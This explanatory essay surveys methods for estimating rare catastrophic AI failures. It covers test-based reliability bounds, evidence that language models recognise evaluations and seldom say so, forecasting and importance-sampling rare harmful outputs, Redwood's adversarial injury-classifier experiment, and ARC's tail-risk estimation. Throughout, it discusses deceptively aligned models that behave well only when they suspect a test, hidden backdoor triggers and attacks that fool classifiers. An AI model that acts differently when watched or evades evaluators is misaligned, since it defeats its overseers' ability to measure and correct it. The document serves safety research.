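Littlewood and Strigini also asked what someone with no prior opinion should believe after a clean test. They found that after t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another t hours is t₀/(t₀ + t), so the system has even odds of lasting as long again as it already has. If we count trials instead of hours, three million clean trials give only about a 3% chance of getting through the next 100 million uses without a failure. The exact figure depends on how one represents having no opinion, but no reasonable choice would make it high. Greater confidence requires strong grounds for trusting the system before the test begins. They looked for such grounds in good development methods, proofs and experience with similar products, and concluded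 that these help but fall well short of what the strictest targets require.

Later authors have been somewhat less pessimistic. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest safety level, yet recognises that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

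Butler and Finelli themselves found an exception. Testing time depends on the number of decisions, so a system that rarely makes one is easier to test if each test is quick. With one input a month and a tenth of a second per test, their million years of testing falls to 16 days. AI developers may benefit from this because they can run thousands of copies of a model in parallel, and some of the decisions they worry about most are infrequent. Running three million trials is a large task but a possible one. Making each trial realistic and judging the result correctly is harder, and can take much longer than running the trial.

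Aviation's one-in-a-billion figure also can't be applied directly to AI. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, treats it only as an analogy, because alignment has no accident statistics, its failure modes are poorly defined, and the systems keep changing. He keeps the principle that stronger evidence is necessary when a failure would be worse or harder to reverse. OpenAI added a similar caution about its own tests to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication, stating that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

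### Models that recognise a test

A language model, unlike a flight computer, may look for clues that it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to sort 746 transcripts into those from tests (413) and those from real use (333). They scored each model by how often it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three closed-source developers scored higher than its predecessors.

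Models mention their suspicions much less consistently when nobody asks:

- Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% over the course of training.
- *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) gives a rate of roughly 9% for Claude Opus 4.7 in one alignment test.
- *SayDo* (2026), which tests models that control robots, found signs of suspicion in the visible reasoning for 19% of hazardous tasks with a single exchange and 6% of those in which the model controlled the robot step by step.
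- *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found an extremely low rate, which it treats as a lower bound because a model can be aware of a test without writing it down.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) warns that how often models say they suspect a test may be an unreliable measure of their awareness. The clearest evidence comes from UK AISI's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, which IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* summarises. The model correctly identified 80% of tests, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. Measurements inside a model also show that recognition varies with the task. *The Evaluation Differential* cites signs of it in about 26% of problems from a standard coding benchmark, 16% of a test for destructive coding and under 1% of real conversations.

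Recognising a test does not necessarily change what a model does. In *SayDo*, the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of episodes when it suspected a test and 39% when it did not. Suspicion may not have caused this difference, since the episodes that looked like tests may have differed in other ways, and the paper found no systematic effect on outcomes. A test can also make a model look less safe than it is, as well as safer. In one episode, the model suspected a test, guessed that it was expected to carry out a hazardous pour, and did so.

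Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 provides stronger evidence, in a passage Ivanov quotes. When Anthropic suppressed one internal signal associated with recognising tests, the model's misaligned behaviour increased moderately.

This matters most for high-stakes failures, because developers have fewer other ways to measure them. For low-stakes failures, developers can sample the model's decisions in actual use. They can't wait for a catastrophe to appear in such a sample, so they have to stage an opportunity for one. These staged opportunities are often conspicuous, because real work rarely gives an agent both a motive for blackmail and the means to carry it out.

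Anthropic ran into this problem with Claude Haiku 4.5. In a passage quoted by the software developer Willison (2025), the company declined to report full results from extreme scenarios that gave the model opportunities for acts such as blackmail and attempted murder. The model had often said that it was in a test, so Anthropic did not trust its behaviour to show what it would do in a real situation of that kind. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had a similar experience with Opus 4.6. In another passage that Ivanov quotes, Apollo found no egregious misalignment, but the model showed so much awareness of being tested that Apollo didn't believe it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

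Suppose that a model recognises a random 80% of tests and always behaves well in those. Only 600,000 of three million clean trials are then informative, so the bound weakens from one in a million to one in 200,000. A company might accept that. But a deceptively aligned model may misbehave only when it is confident that it is in real use, and so behave well even in tests that leave it unsure. The bound then depends on how many tests would convince the model that they are real, which none of the rates above measures. If no test would convince it, three million clean trials place no limit on how often it will misbehave in use.

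### Forecasting rare failures from near misses

The 3/n rule uses only whether each trial passed or failed. Language models can provide more information because they sample each word from probabilities that developers can often compute. A model that refused a dangerous request may still have had a one in 10,000 chance of answering it. Researchers can use these probabilities to try to forecast failures that are too rare to appear in a test of limited size.

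*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), work done at Anthropic, defines a query's elicitation probability as the chance that one randomly sampled response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. It then uses the highest elicitation probabilities in a small test set to forecast the highest one among a large number of queries.

Suppose that the riskiest query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. Jones and colleagues assume that each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the exponent by the same factor, here two thirds. The riskiest query in 10,000 should then have a probability of about 10^−2.67, or 0.2%, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 10^−1.78, or 1.7%. They fit the trend to the ten highest probabilities in the test set. To do this, they convert each probability p to a score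 ψ = −log(−log p) and assume that, far enough into the tail, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls linearly as the score rises. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, predicts this linear relationship for one family of distributions, which includes the Gumbel distribution.

The main experiment used queries designed to elicit instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. It tested 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability that any single query would succeed among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, though 72% were within a factor of ten. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. A simpler method, which fits a curve to the whole test set instead of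 only its tail, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude.

The direction of an error also matters, because an underestimate gives developers false confidence. The tail method underestimated the risk in 34% of forecasts, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

Most of these forecasts estimated the probability that a model would produce one fixed harmful sentence. That probability takes little compute to calculate, but it omits every other way of giving the same instructions. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled complete responses and searched them for a telltale keyword, and the average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. They also forecast how often different instructions from developers would lead a model to choose power-seeking, self-preservation or copying itself elsewhere in multiple-choice questions. The average error was 5 percentage points, rising to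 14 on questions where no instructions in the test set had made the bad answer more likely than not. These questions are closer to the concerns about high-stakes failures, but a model may act differently as an agent than its multiple-choice answers suggest.

The method assumes that queries in deployment come from the same distribution as those in the test. Jones and colleagues did not study people who adapt their queries to the model. The largest deployment in their experiments was about 1,000 times the size of the test set. They expect the trend to hold for billions of queries, but nobody has checked this.

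### Sampling from a deliberately unsafe version

Measuring a small probability of a harmful answer by repeated sampling takes a lot of computation, but checking only one response per request can miss many requests that a model will sometimes answer harmfully. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five openly available models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely response, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When its responses were sampled at random 10,000 times per request, it answered 74% of them harmfully at least once.

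To need fewer attempts, Angell and colleagues change the model's internal activity so that it is more likely to give harmful answers. They sample from this unsafe version, then correct for the change. Each harmful answer is weighted by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. Suppose 50 of 500 answers from the unsafe version are harmful, and each was 1,000 times more likely under that version than under the original. The estimate for the original model is 50/500 × 1/1,000, or one in 10,000. Ordinary sampling would need about 10,000 attempts on average to see one such answer.

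This technique, importance sampling, matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Angell and colleagues checked it against 10,000 ordinary samples per request and left out requests for which those samples contained no harmful answer. The comparison therefore supports estimates down to around one in 10,000. Some of their estimates are far smaller, including one of 5 in a trillion, and the comparison can't confirm those.

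When Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase the requests without trying to trick the target, small changes in wording sometimes changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, one model's probability rose from about one in a million to 19%. An estimate for one wording may therefore be far off for another wording of the same request.

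Angell and colleagues randomly split 7,725 rephrased requests and used 30% of them to predict the worst case among the other 70%, which stood in for new queries. If F(τ) is the share of test queries with a risk no higher than τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is 1 − F(τ)^n. They report close agreement between forecast and outcome but give no number for the error. This is a much easier test than forecasting for 1,000 times as many queries, because the larger set was only about 2.3 times the size of the smaller one and both contained rewordings of the same 309 requests.

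Importance sampling assumes that the unsafe version of the model produces, reasonably often, every important kind of failure that the original can produce. If researchers make a model more willing to answer dangerous questions, they may learn nothing about its tendency to sabotage code. They also need access to the model's weights and a judge that recognises harmful outputs. Angell and colleagues used AI judges and acknowledge that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could produce harm that these judges miss. Their experiments covered single exchanges with models that do not reason at length before answering, so they provide little evidence yet about agents.

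### When the tail forecast fails

*Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives a mathematical explanation for the errors in Jones and colleagues' forecasts. For almost any realistic size of test and deployment, fitting a line to the ten highest scores tends to overestimate risk. Overestimating is the safer error, and this tendency is consistent with the finding that only 34% of forecasts were underestimates. The shape of the tail can strengthen or weaken the tendency. In an analysis of WildChat, a collection of a million real chats, tail shapes differed a lot between measures of risk and between sizes of test set, so no single correction would work for all of them.

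A forecast from random testing can be dangerously low when a rare type of failure is missing from the test but present in use. Schwarzer and Niekum built an example in a small grid world, where a program has to reach a goal while avoiding traps. About 0.15% of the layouts are full of traps and the rest have none. A test set contains 0.15 trapped layouts on average, so about 86% of test sets contain none, while a deployment 20 times larger contains about three. When the forecast comes from a line fitted only to trap-free layouts, it is too low because it doesn't account for failures in the trapped ones.

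They created the same problem for a small language model instructed to keep a password secret. Most prompts were moderately difficult, and a few were attacks optimised to extract the password. In one illustrative case, the highest chance of a leak was forecast to be about 35% but was actually about 93%.

Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to train the model so that its failures are easier to forecast. However, a model can become more predictable by getting worse. In the illustrative case, training brought the forecast to within a percentage point of the truth but raised the highest chance of a leak to about 98%. In their main experiments, they therefore blocked training updates that would raise the risk on any input. The forecast's squared error (on a logarithmic scale) then fell by a factor of about 60 for the language model, and the worst leaks became far less likely. They describe both experiments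 as deliberately small, with a language model of 0.6 billion parameters and an eight-by-eight grid. The training also used examples of the rare attacks, which developers would not have for a failure they had never seen.

Random testing can miss a model that deliberately misbehaves only when it sees a sign of real use. The model's chance of misbehaving could be practically zero on every input without that sign, so a test that lacks the sign would contain no near misses to extrapolate from. A larger random sample would help only if it included the sign. Otherwise, developers have to search for inputs that trigger the failure or look for evidence of it inside the model.

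## Searching for failures: the injury-classifier experiment

Developers can make the search for failures part of training, as Christiano described in 2016 in *Learning with catastrophes*. In the ideal form, developers test the system in every possible environment before each episode of real use. If a judge marks any run as catastrophic, they train the system not to repeat it and search again. Christiano argued that a competent learner would need only a limited number of corrections before the search found no more catastrophes.

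Nobody can search every environment, so Christiano replaced the exhaustive search with an adversary, a second AI that is rewarded for inventing environments in which the first one causes a catastrophe. The first AI is put to real use only after the adversary has failed a set number of times in a row. The hope is that if a strong adversary can't provoke a catastrophe, the real world won't either. Christiano saw serious problems with this approach and doubted that it could work on its own.

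### Christiano's survey of worst-case techniques

In February 2018, Christiano surveyed ways to improve a system's behaviour in the worst case. He considered the difficulty of doing this one of the most likely reasons why aligning systems built with existing machine-learning methods might be impossible.

Christiano narrowed the goal by setting aside benign failures, in which a system meets a situation it can't handle and performs badly. He thought developers couldn't eliminate these in the worst case and didn't need to. In a malign failure, the system remains competent but works towards a goal that nobody intended. He thought these failures were less likely and perhaps avoidable. He admitted that the line between the two can blur. If a system predicts a person's preferences slightly wrongly and then searches for the plan that best satisfies its prediction, it is competently pursuing the wrong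 goal.

Christiano's survey covered adversarial training, verification and transparency. With adversarial training, there may always be another failure that the adversary hasn't found. He gave the example of a system whose Nth failure takes 2^N seconds to find. The 20th would take about 12 days and the 30th about 34 years. An adversary a thousand times faster would find only ten more failures in the same time.

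Verification means proving mathematically that no input makes the system behave badly. Proofs about large networks are extremely hard, and nobody knows how to write down the property to prove. One partial answer is to train a slow but trustworthy model of the human judge and prove that a fast system never does anything the slow model would call catastrophic. A commenter pointed out that most verification methods check the specification constantly, on the assumption that each check takes almost no compute, whereas running a model of careful human judgement would take a lot.

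Transparency means looking inside a model to understand what it is computing. Christiano was hopeful about it because a competent betrayal has to use parts of the network that researchers can observe working on ordinary data, since training makes a part competent only if that part does something during training. But he warned against repeatedly training on the failures researchers find, because this could remove the failures people understand and leave the ones they don't. He thought developers should treat such a discovery as a near miss and seriously rework the project, unless they had great faith in their methods.

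The techniques can support one another. For example, a researcher who can see what a model is computing can tell the adversary where to look. Christiano thought the techniques were much more likely to work if the judge was more capable than the model being trained, as he had called for in 2016.

### A story generator that must not injure anyone

Christiano, who sat on Redwood Research's board, later proposed the project in which Redwood tried adversarial training on a language model. Ziegler and colleagues built a system that reads three sentences of a story and writes the next one. The stand-in for catastrophe was a new injury to a person or animal, at least as bad as a bruise or cut. Illness and death also counted.

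A generator with 2.7 billion parameters, trained on fan fiction, proposed sentences, and a classifier with 304 million parameters scored each one for the probability of an injury. If the score was above a threshold, the system threw the sentence away and drew another, up to 100 times. The team trained only the classifier against attacks.

A program can't reliably check for injuries, so the experiment needed people to label the text. Ziegler told Filan that the team wanted this difficulty, because developers of powerful systems won't have a formal specification of catastrophe either. He said that if researchers had an automatic check, they might be tempted to use it far more often than they could consult people in reality.

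The baseline classifier learned from 166,210 labelled snippets, each consisting of three sentences and a continuation. The team then attacked it in three rounds:

1. Contractors wrote snippets that contained an injury but that the classifier scored below 5%. They could see the score change as they edited. This produced 1,492 training snippets.
2. GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, paraphrased the contractors' snippets. The team kept the versions that the classifier accepted and had people label them, which added 12,514.
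3. Contractors rewrote snippets with a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the score and suggested replacements that would lower it. This added 4,904.

After each round, the team trained a new classifier on all the data collected so far. Each time, they removed as many ordinary snippets as they had added new examples, so that any improvement would come from the kind of data, not the amount.

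They also tried to train a language model to write the attacks, without much success. They had no automatic way to check whether a snippet really contained an injury, so they rewarded the model for text on which two classifiers disagreed. Often this was harmless text that one classifier had wrongly rejected, and the snippets were not very varied.

The team then had to decide how strict to make the filter. A classifier that rejects everything never misses an injury, but it leaves the system unable to write stories. Raters therefore compared filtered sentences with unfiltered ones, and the team made the filter as strict as it could without clearly reducing quality. The final filter rejected any sentence with a score above about 0.2%. It rejected about a quarter of harmless text, but raters still preferred its sentences in 49.4% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no loss of quality.

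### What random testing and adversarial search found

The results before and after all three rounds were as follows, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| | Baseline classifier | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries missed in ordinary text | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Harmless text rejected | 25.5% | 24.5% |
| Estimated injuries per 100,000 filtered sentences | 3.0 (0 to 7.0) | 2.2 (0 to 5.6) |
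| Time for a contractor to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes (12 to 14) | 26 minutes (24 to 29) |
| Time without the tool | 20 minutes (16 to 24) | 44 minutes (31 to 67) |

The random test could not distinguish the classifiers, even though people had labelled 100,033 snippets for it. Two misses in 2,447 are compatible with a true miss rate from about 0.01% to 0.3%. If adversarial training had halved the miss rate, the team would have needed about 2.3 million labelled snippets per classifier to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual level of significance, using a separate test set for each classifier. Even if the original test had found no misses, it would only have ruled out miss rates above about 0.12%, by the 3/n rule.

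Adversarial search did reveal differences between the four classifiers. In the main comparison, contractors attacked them over 14 days, switching from day to day without knowing which one they faced. Each successive classifier took longer to fool, and the last took about twice as long as the first. Examples that fooled an earlier classifier often failed against a later one, but examples written against the last classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier ones. The last classifier's remaining failures were therefore mostly old ones that training had not removed.

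Deliberate search is also much cheaper per failure than random sampling. Redwood estimated that finding one failure of the baseline classifier by random sampling would take about 30,000 labelled snippets and cost roughly $10,000, while a contractor with the tool could find one for about $8. Most of this saving comes from searching deliberately rather than from the tool, since contractors without the tool needed only seven minutes more to find one.

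However, the time needed to find a failure depends on who is searching, what tools they have and what they count as success. If it doubles, the system has become harder for those people to break, but nobody can convert that into the probability of a catastrophe in use. The random test does estimate a probability, but only for ordinary text. *Why Improving AI Reliability Metrics May Not Lead to Reliability*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, similarly warns that a machine learning model that does well on one measure of reliability may not do well on another. It also reports that several techniques improved more than one measure, so the measures are somewhat related.

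Both measures showed that some failures remained. Contractors could still make the final classifier fail in under half an hour. At its estimated rate of 2.2 missed injuries per 100,000 sentences, it would let through about 2,200 in 100 million sentences. Christiano had hoped for a classifier that caught injuries with something like 10 to 30 nines of reliability, where 99.9% is three nines, but the final classifier caught 99.92% of them.

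Most of the reliability on ordinary text came from the strict threshold. About 2.4% of the generator's unfiltered sentences contained an injury, and the baseline filter cut this by a factor of about 800 before any adversarial training. The filter could be this strict because a story can usually continue in many harmless ways, and the generator can easily try again. Ziegler and colleagues did not know whether this would hold for other open-ended tasks. A company might find a server agent useless if a quarter of its harmless commands were blocked, especially during an outage, when only one command may help.

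### The experiment covers only failures that people can recognise

Because the team assumed that people could identify every injury, the experiment covers only the top-left cell of the earlier table.

Even in a task chosen to be easy, attacks made the labels less reliable. Two labellers disagreed on 0.39% of the ordinary test snippets but on 10.2% of the adversarial ones. The contractors' instructions encouraged ambiguous snippets, because making an injury ambiguous is often the easiest way to lower the classifier's score while keeping the injury. The team had also left out the "unsure" option in the test by mistake, so labellers had to mark many borderline snippets as either containing an injury or not.

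Reading the missed examples also reveals a difference that the equal scores on the random test don't show. The baseline classifier missed a sentence that clearly implied a character's death, but the final classifier caught it. The final classifier's two misses were a remark that someone "didn't look so good" the last time the speaker saw him, and a reference to a character's past life, which technically implies a death. This looks like an improvement, but two examples are far too few to establish one.

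Both the search and the random test would miss any injury that people could not recognise. Contractors would not submit it as a successful attack, so the recorded time to find a failure would be longer than it should be.

The experiment also differs from deceptive alignment because the classifier failed by making mistakes, not by behaving well until it had an opportunity to misbehave. Christiano guessed that this reduced the project's value by something like a factor of two, not a hundred, because the attackers still had to find rare failures in a task that was easy to judge. But a search that finds sentences a small model misunderstands may do little to find the conditions under which a capable model would deliberately misbehave.

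### Redwood's reassessment

Ziegler told Filan in August 2022 that the results were "a little bit disappointing". A month later, writing as dmz (2022) in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, he said the team had fallen well short of its aim of building a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never produced an injury. He also regretted that Redwood's first announcement had given too positive an impression.

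His main evidence was a failure that a researcher constructed after the paper came out. Using the rewriting tool, the researcher took about 40 minutes to produce a sentence in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly, followed by a string of irrelevant military phrases. The classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of containing an injury, which was low enough to pass. The paper includes a similar example that took a researcher about an hour.

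These examples, which the researchers found by looking for gross failures, weaken one of the paper's more encouraging findings, that the contractors' successful attacks seemed milder against the later classifiers. The worst of ten sampled examples against the baseline mentioned the loss of a character's only hand, while the worst against the final classifier only implied that a character's father had died at some earlier time. But a single researcher rated those examples, and the contractors had no incentive to look for anything worse. They got credit for any injury that the classifier missed, so they stayed near the border of the definition.

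Follow-up work suggested that the classifier had not learned much from the attacks. With a 50% threshold instead of the very strict one, it classified more than 99% of held-out tool-assisted rewrites as harmless, although labellers had marked about two thirds of them as injuries. Ziegler attributed this to the model's small size and the small number of such examples, about 6,000.

Ziegler also suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier detecting signs of an attack. The tool tends to produce strange wording, so a classifier can learn to flag strange wording without getting any better at identifying injuries. It would then take longer to fool with the same tool but be no safer against an injury described in ordinary prose. He expected this problem to persist for much more capable systems. If attacks can be told apart from ordinary inputs, a model may learn to defend only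 against those attacks.

The reassessment suggested that Redwood could have paid contractors for the most blatant failures they could find and retrained the model after every small batch. Redwood had updated the model only once while collecting tool-assisted examples. Contractors had reused simple tricks, and more frequent retraining might have taught the model to defeat them, which would have forced contractors to look for new ones.

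Ziegler also wanted a different task. The classifier could let an injury through because it didn't understand the sentence, so a larger model would have done better, but researchers wouldn't have learned much about alignment from the improvement. The catastrophes that most concern Redwood require skill, such as breaking into a data centre and feeding false data to its operators. A system with that skill can avoid causing the catastrophe by not using the skill. To imitate this, the team could have counted only vividly described injuries as failures and trained the generator itself to avoid them. A weak generator would then almost never fail, and a generator able to write such descriptions should also be able to learn not to write them.

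### How much the disappointing result counts against adversarial training

Some critics thought the outcome was predictable. Researchers had spent almost a decade trying to protect image classifiers from adversarial inputs, and the best classifiers still got fewer than half of images right on a standard test when an attacker made barely visible changes. Redwood, by contrast, had let its attackers write anything. An adviser to Redwood's later work replied that any ambitious project's failure can be made to look predictable afterwards, and that the problem was worth choosing but the execution had been too slow. Another defender argued that text classifiers were a better comparison than image classifiers, and that Redwood's seemed considerably more robust than a comparable one from Meta.

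Redwood did not claim to have shown that adversarial training fails, because too many of the disappointing results could have come from the small model, the contractors' incentives or the infrequent retraining. The team moved on to simpler tasks that a computer could check, and still did not restrict the attacker. According to the adviser, the team stopped after several months because they had made less progress than they wanted.

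The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the most that adversarial training could achieve, but it does suggest that a modest version falls far short of what high-stakes settings require. Training on nearly 19,000 adversarial snippets doubled the time attackers needed, while some observers had hoped for an improvement of many orders of magnitude.

Larger models should avoid some of these mistakes. One reader gave GPT-3 a version of the exploding-eyes passage, and it correctly found the injury when told to go through the text step by step. However, the researcher had built that attack against a different model, so testing GPT-3's robustness would have required attacking GPT-3 itself.

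Attacks on far more capable models still succeed. When safety researchers tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 2026, they found its built-in safeguards brittle in several high-risk areas, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. This shows that scale alone has not made models robust, but it doesn't show how much adversarial training helps. Measuring that would require comparing the same model before and after such training. Schwarzer and Niekum's password experiment made that comparison and found an improvement, but only in a small model that had trained on the same rare kind of attack.

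Christiano wanted AI companies to build large departments devoted to attacking their own models, free to invent implausible situations and to count as a failure anything that even resembled deliberate harm. He did not think developers should necessarily train on everything these departments found. A model trained on every known failure may have learned to avoid only those, and the developers would have no known failures left to test it with. He expected the remaining danger to come mainly from a model much smarter than its attackers, which could cause harm too subtle for them to notice.

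An attacker can also know that a failure exists and still be unable to trigger it. Filan quotes an example from Redwood's paper that uses a hash, a function that turns any text into a string of seemingly random bits. Suppose a model misbehaves only when the hash of its input begins with 80 zeros. Even an attacker who could read this rule in the model's weights would have to try about 2^80 inputs to find one, which would take about 38 million years at a billion inputs per second. A real model is more likely to misbehave in response to something its developers can't fake, such as a record of financial transactions that takes years to accumulate.

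To address this, Redwood proposed relaxed adversarial training, in which the adversary can describe a situation without constructing it, and the developers penalise the model if it would misbehave there. Nobody on the team had worked out how to do this for a large network. The Alignment Research Center criticises adversarial training partly because it needs an example of each failure, so it can't remove failures that nobody can produce.

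## Estimating the chance of a failure nobody has found

People can sometimes calculate how likely an event is without ever seeing it. Anyone who understands dice, for example, can work out that the chance of throwing ten sixes in a row is about one in 60 million. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) proposes a similar calculation for AI catastrophes, based on the model's internal structure. The paper comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a theoretical research group that Christiano founded and now leads again. The method is meant for failures so rare or so well hidden that neither random tests nor attackers will produce one.

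### The detector, the model and the inputs

ARC's example is a powerful engineering assistant that reads a project description and suggests an action. It must never suggest anything that would cause large-scale harm, such as building a doomsday device. The calculation needs three things:

- a model M, which turns a project description x into a suggested action M(x)
- a catastrophe detector C, which outputs 1 if the action would cause large-scale harm and 0 if it would not
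- an input distribution D, a process that generates project descriptions at random

The goal is to estimate the probability that the detector fires on a random input, P(C(M(x)) = 1) for x drawn from D. ARC reserves "catastrophic" for behaviour that must never occur in the real world. This is a higher standard than Christiano used in 2016, so a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian no longer qualifies.

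Developers with such a detector could run it on every action before carrying it out. ARC assumes that this would take too many resources, as Redwood's team assumed about its human reviewers. ARC adds that blocking an action could be catastrophic in an emergency with no safe alternative. The developers therefore use the detector, C, only in training.

The distribution D can represent a team of attackers. Suppose their method of inventing inputs would find a catastrophe once in a trillion attempts. They will almost certainly find nothing, but the probability is still one in a trillion. Developers who could calculate this probability could also train the model to reduce it. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a version of this training in which one optimiser changes D to raise the probability while another changes M to lower it. Ordinary adversarial training does the same with inputs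 that someone has found.

### Why a small probability could expose a deceptive model

A deceptively aligned model may be very good at telling tests from real use, but it will occasionally be wrong. Suppose that once in ten billion tests, it mistakes a test for real use and acts on the mistake. Three million tests would then have only a 0.03% chance of catching it. A benign model, by contrast, could suggest a working doomsday device only by accident, and because catastrophic plans are complicated, the probability of that might be 10⁻⁴⁰.

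In this invented example, both models would pass every test that anyone could feasibly run, but their failure probabilities differ by a factor of 10³⁰. An estimate that was wrong by a factor of a million could still distinguish them. ARC therefore thinks that an estimator can be useful without being accurate, as long as it detects that the model would deliberately cause a catastrophe under some conditions.

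This argument depends heavily on the detector, which ARC says it does not currently know how to build. ARC's default plan is to have a weaker but trusted AI examine each of the stronger model's actions. The weaker AI would have more time than the stronger model had, and it could question that model, run experiments, and flag anything it doesn't understand.

Such a detector could still miss catastrophes. If it only rarely recognises a certain kind of harmful action, the estimate will be too low but may still separate a deceptive model from a benign one. ARC gives the example of an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. A thief skilled at tampering with the sensors might get caught once in a trillion attempts, and training the AI to reduce the probability of detectable tampering might also protect against the attempts that nobody would detect. Unlike random testing and adversarial search, the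 method could therefore reach some failures that a reviewer would almost never recognise. But if the detector has no chance of recognising some catastrophic action, a deceptive model that has learned this can look exactly like a benign one.

False alarms can also make a deceptive model hard to tell from a safe one. If harmless but odd actions trigger the detector once in a billion inputs, a safe model and a deceptive model that fails once in ten billion inputs would both have an estimated risk of about one in a billion. ARC's assumption that a model can be useful while almost never triggering the detector therefore matters as much as its assumption that the detector catches catastrophes.

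ARC plans to improve the detector through mechanistic anomaly detection, which means distinguishing actions that look harmless because they are harmless from actions that look harmless because the model chose them to look that way. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a personal account by an ARC researcher, reports that nobody has yet turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. In 2024 ARC gave finding a good detector a low priority because it thought it was more likely to fail at the estimation problem.

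### How knowledge of structure replaces trials

*Competing with sampling* gives a simple example of how an estimate could avoid the search for failures. Suppose that researchers examine the detector and discover that it fires only when three conditions all hold. They also establish that the conditions are independent, and that each holds for one input in a million. The probability that all three hold is

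10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

Random testing would need about 10¹⁸ trials to see one such case. Researchers who know the structure can measure each condition separately. About three million trials in all would show each condition only about once on average. Measuring each probability to within about 10% would take roughly 300 million trials, which is still about three billion times fewer than 10¹⁸.

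Almost all of the reduction in testing comes from assuming that the three conditions are independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. This error is especially likely in the case that matters most, because a model that decides to cause a catastrophe will bring about everything the catastrophe requires. Researchers therefore have to understand how the conditions are connected inside the model, which they can't learn by measuring each condition separately.

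For a real network, ARC's 2024 post sketches a layer-by-layer method. The method models the inputs with a simple distribution, such as a bell curve in many dimensions, then finds the distribution of the same kind that best fits the first layer's activations (the numbers it produces). It repeats this for each later layer. The detector is also a neural network, so the method continues through its layers and ends with a probability that the detector outputs 1.

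ARC considers this method fundamentally flawed, partly because it doesn't keep track of how the network computed each number. Suppose one layer computes a complicated yes-or-no function of the input, and the next layer computes it again and checks that the two answers match. They always will, but the method can't predict the function's output, so it treats the answers as independent coin flips and estimates a 50% chance of a match.

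The method also has trouble with combinations of activations that no input could produce. If it assigns them any probability, a model that checks its own consistency will make the estimate meaningless, but if it rules them all out, its estimate can't reflect reasonable doubt. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model has exactly one catastrophic input among N possible ones, and otherwise it has none. A sensible estimate of the risk is 1/(2N). A method restricted to possible activations can give an estimate above zero only if it has in effect found the catastrophic input, which is the search it was meant to avoid.

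### Wu and Hilton's experiment

In work for ARC, Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested several estimation methods on models with one, two and four layers, small enough for them to find the true probabilities. As a stand-in for a catastrophe, they used the event that a model rated a particular token (a word or part of a word) as the most likely to come next. For each of eight kinds of input, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or random English words, they picked 256 tokens that each model produced with a probability between one in a billion and one in 100,000.

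They found the true probabilities by running each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs. Each estimation method could use only about 65,500 runs, in which even the most common of these tokens would probably not appear.

The methods belonged to two families. One was importance sampling, which Angell and colleagues applied to a model's outputs. Here it draws more of the inputs that favour the target token. One version adjusts the probability of each input token separately. The other takes a random walk through possible inputs, replacing one token at a time. Both versions have to find inputs that actually produce the target.

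Activation extrapolation doesn't need an input that causes the failure. The main version records the model's last internal activations on ordinary inputs, splits each one into two parts, and combines every first part with every second part. This treats the parts as independent and turns 65,500 recorded activations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the target token. A simpler version measures how far the target token's score falls below the highest score on each input and fits a bell curve to those gaps.

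Importance sampling gave the best estimates, followed by the recombination method. The bell curve barely beat guessing the same number for every token, which Wu and Hilton treat as equivalent to naive sampling. Among the importance-sampling methods, adjusting tokens separately worked better on smaller models and the random walk worked better on larger ones. Wu and Hilton think this is because larger models depend more on how tokens combine. According to ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, more advanced sampling methods might have done better, but the team did not try them because it was more interested in extrapolation.

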